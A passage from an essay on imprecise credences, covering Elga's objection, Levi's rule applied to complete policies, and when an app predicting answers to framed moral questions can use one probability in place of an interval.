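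For software, planning ahead looks like a good solution. Elga objects that a person has no reason to follow an old plan when doing so makes no difference to anything they care about. A program doesn't need one, because it will carry out whatever policy its designer chooses for the whole sequence. If the designer applies Levi's rule to complete policies, "refuse both" is ruled out, since "accept both" is better by $5 under every member of the set. In practice, though, the designer has to know which decisions belong to the same sequence, and an app that treats each reader separately may never detect that its choices add up to an avoidable loss.

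### When one probability is enough

A single probability is enough if the task is to predict how people will answer under a known mix of framings, because the interval then mostly describes mixes that won't occur. If the mix is unknown but stable, a developer can often estimate it by observing which wordings people use, and then replace the interval with one number.

A single probability also suffices if every value in the set leads to the same action. Item 2 meets this condition with the costs above. Item 1 would too if an unnecessary warning cost 2 instead of 10, because a warning would then cost at most 1.20 on average and the alternatives at least 4. A wide interval calls for caution only if the best option changes within it.

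If the frame is visible when the model predicts, one probability per frame is better than the pooled number or the interval. The encyclopedia's practical defence of sets is that a model of belief should be as complicated as its use requires, and no more. The same principle favours the simpler label in all these cases.

An interval is worth using when the mix of frames is unknown or likely to change, the best action depends on that mix, and nobody can justify a particular set of weights. An app whose users phrase moral questions in their own words meets these conditions, provided that the tested frames are a fair sample of those phrasings. If the mix later becomes clear, the stored counts can be used to calculate a single probability instead.
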